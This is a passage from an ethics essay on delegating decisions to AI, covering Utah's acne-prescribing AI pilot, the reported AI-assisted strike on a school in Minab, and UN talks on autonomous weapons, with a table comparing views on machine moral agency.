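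Nolla's pilot should follow the same principle. The first part is easy to justify because physicians approve every prescription. Daily review is reasonable afterwards if they have found few mistakes. Before moving to weekly samples, Utah should look at how patients' skin responded and whether the AI referred the right people to a doctor, because treating 500 patients is not in itself evidence of safety.

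### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. A preliminary Pentagon assessment found that the United States was responsible.

How much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school is still in dispute. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline overstates AI's role, since the officials described it as only one of several causes.

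According to this account, US databases listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. A 2018 satellite picture showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had also cut the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

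US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used Maven, an AI targeting system built by Palantir, to do in minutes work that had taken staff hours. Some personnel reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for the school. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that checks for problems human reviewers have missed.

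EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to Bloomberg. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its review in late October. A UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

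If Petraeus is right, the United States did not entrust the decision to Maven, because a person approved it. But approval protects people only if the person giving it has time to find mistakes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten teams sharing the work equally, all within that day, would have had about 14 minutes per target. Staff may have prepared many targets earlier, so the real time per target is unknown, but it would be hard to discover in 14 minutes that a database was nine years out of date.

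The other answers are also bad. The deaths were irreversible, and the children had not consented to any risk. Deciding whether to attack a site next to a school requires knowing that the school is there and making a moral judgement about the danger to the children. Nobody had publicly answered for the strike when the officials spoke to Bloomberg, although they said the report had been nearly complete for months.

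There is also no good evidence that Maven makes targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it reduced harm when US forces first used it in Somalia, and civilian harm there increased afterwards. Maven may not have caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But an army needs evidence that such a system helps before relying on it.

Given these answers, nobody should have permitted targeting at this speed with so few checks, whether or not the software malfunctioned. If Bloomberg's account is right, staff relied on Maven to catch old intelligence without making sure that it could, which would have been a serious mistake even if the software worked as Palantir designed it.

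A machine with moral agency probably would not have saved the children. If it had believed the database, it would have acted in ignorance of the circumstances, which Aristotle thought could excuse someone. A conscientious agent might have asked for a recent picture before attacking. But the people involved were already moral agents, and they did not find the mistake in time. They needed accurate information and more time to check it.

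### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International law could stop armies from deciding for themselves whether to permit autonomous weapons, but governments have not agreed on new rules. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Instead, they asked a group of experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

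The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

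Russia's argument is partly right, because those laws already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses. But the countries that want a treaty reply that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. The laws do not settle, for example, how much time a person should get to check a target that software suggests.

The title of Stanciuc's (2026) report on the talks, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, comes from a remark very like the argument on the old IBM page. Applied to weapons, the remark supports making a person accountable for each attack, but it does not by itself show that the person must choose every target.

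A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to Minab. UN guidance defines such weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so the Americans did not use one if a person approved the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which regretted the outcome of the talks, wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Three days after the talks ended, it published its president's appeal to the UN Security Council to keep the conduct of war within human control (ICRC, 2026). Such rules could help with cases like Minab if they required that whoever approves an attack has enough time and information to reject it, but not if they only required a person to press the button.

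### Where moral agency changes the verdict

The table compares three views about a machine that is not a moral agent. In the last case, which is imaginary, tests in realistic conditions have shown that a weapon kills half as many civilians as soldiers would, the weapon lowers the risk to every group of civilians, and a commander answers for using it.

| Case | Only results matter | Lack of moral agency counts against the machine but can be outweighed | Only a moral agent may do the task |
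|---|---|---|---|
| Acne AI, while a physician approves every prescription | Permit | Permit | Permit, because the physician decides |
| Acne AI, when it prescribes by itself | Permit if the results are good | Permit if the results are good, because little is at stake | Refuse |
| Targeting as Bloomberg described it at Minab | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The imaginary weapon | Permit | Depends on how much weight moral agency has | Refuse |

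The views differ most on the imaginary weapon, because it does well on everything except acting for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues could permit it if they thought the lives saved outweighed that inability, while Semler would prohibit it because its victims have so much at stake. No army has shown that it has such a weapon, so for now this disagreement should seldom determine whether a real weapon is permitted.

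The strictest view also forbids the acne AI from prescribing a cream on its own, even if it prescribes better than physicians. Someone who finds that hard to accept could apply the view only to grave decisions, but would then have to explain why saving more lives should count for less when the stakes are higher.

If these machines were moral agents, the strictest view would no longer rule out the acne AI or the imaginary weapon. Sparrow's objection that nobody is responsible for what a weapon does would also be much weaker, at least if the machine could suffer punishment. But the kind of targeting Bloomberg described would still be unacceptable. A morally responsible acne AI would also still need a company behind it because, as Da Silva points out, a machine without legal personhood would probably have no funds of its own to compensate a patient.

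### Completing a task and governing

The six questions suit a machine that completes a task, such as driving a car, but not one that governs a society. They apply only when someone other than the machine sets its limits, checks its results and can withdraw its permission, and an AI that governed would do these things itself. In Utah, the AI's task is to choose a cream, while officials decide which drugs it may prescribe and how many mistakes are too many. The distinction is harder to maintain in war. A commander may give a targeting system only a task, but if it proposes a thousand targets a day and people reject hardly any, it largely determines how the army fights.
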